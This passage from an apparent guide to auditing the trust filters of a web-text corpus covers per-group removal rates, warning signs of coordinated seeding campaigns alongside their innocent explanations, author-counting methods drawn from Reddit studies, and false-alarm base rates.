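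To audit a trust scheme, the builder can record each document's language, topic and account age at posting, then calculate the share of each group that each rule removes. Reviewers should also read about 385 removed documents per group without knowing which rule removed them. That is enough to estimate, to within five percentage points, the share they would have kept. The language labels should come from people or from the community's stated language, because an audit that relied on a language filter's labels would miss that filter's mistakes.

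The builder should also check combinations of groups. If one rule removes 40% of newcomers' text and another independently removes 40% of Swahili text, newcomers who write in Swahili lose 64% of their Swahili text.

### Warning signs in use

Campaigns change their methods, so a scheme that passes these tests may fail later. The following signs deserve a closer look, but each also has an innocent explanation.

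| Sign | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A surge of first-time authors on one subject | A news event, or new publicity for the community | Whether the newcomers repeat the same unusual claim |
| Near-identical claims in many sections | Jokes, quotations, course materials or copied code | Whether the copies have a well-known original |
| An old account suddenly changes its subject or style | A new interest, a sports season or a long break | Whether other accounts made the same change at the same time |
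| A group of accounts posts in step | Activists, fans or a support group | Whether the members disclose the connection, and whether their claims are true |
| Many accounts plant a single link or claim soon after meeting the history requirement | People recommending a popular new product | Whether the accounts' earlier posts look like filler |
| One language or topic shrinks in the corpus | The platform blocked the crawler, or people moved elsewhere | Whether the text also shrank in the raw crawl |

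News events can look much like campaigns. Comments in r/PublicFreakout, a subreddit for videos of public outbursts, rose by 620% around the protests over the murder of George Floyd, according to *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (2022). Of the accounts that posted toxic comments there, 18% had never posted in the subreddit before. *Surviving an "Eternal September"* (2016) describes a flood of newcomers to r/NoSleep, a subreddit for horror stories, in May 2014. Many broke its rules because they didn't know them.

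A builder can count first-time authors with a method from *Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit* (2020). The method sets aside the first 30 days of data, so that regular members don't look new, and then counts the authors in each later ten-day period who haven't appeared before. In an incomplete crawl, some of these will still be old members, so it is best to compare each section with its own earlier counts.

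Copying is a particularly weak sign of seeding on GitHub. *On Inter-dataset Code Duplication and Data Leakage in Large Language Models* (2024) cites a study of 4.5 million projects in which 70% of the code consisted of clones of earlier files. *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality* (2026) notes that tutorials and course materials account for some of the copying among notebooks (files that mix code with text). *Dolma* (2024) mentions "copypasta" on Reddit, which is text that people repost word for word as a joke.

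Changes in behaviour are also hard to interpret. *Behavior Change in Response to Subreddit Bans and External Events* (2021) found that American football fans' posting shifted at the start and end of the season. Campaigns can also avoid abrupt changes. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) cites evidence that coordinated accounts adjust their timing and language to resemble genuine communities.

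Software can detect coordination fairly well, but *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) reports only limited success in telling authentic coordination from inauthentic. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024) gives activists and mutual support groups as authentic examples, and *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes that memes and viral trends can align people's behaviour without planning. In a case study of coordinated accounts, *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) found that neither toxic nor fearful language identified the groups that spread misleading claims, so someone had to check the claims.

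False alarms will usually outnumber real ones. If a builder monitors 10,000 sections and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm in a given month, the builder will get about 100 false alarms that month. If two real campaigns also set off alarms, about 98% of the alarms are false, and removing text automatically would mostly punish honest writers. The builder can instead hold back new text from the flagged sections until a reviewer has read a sample.
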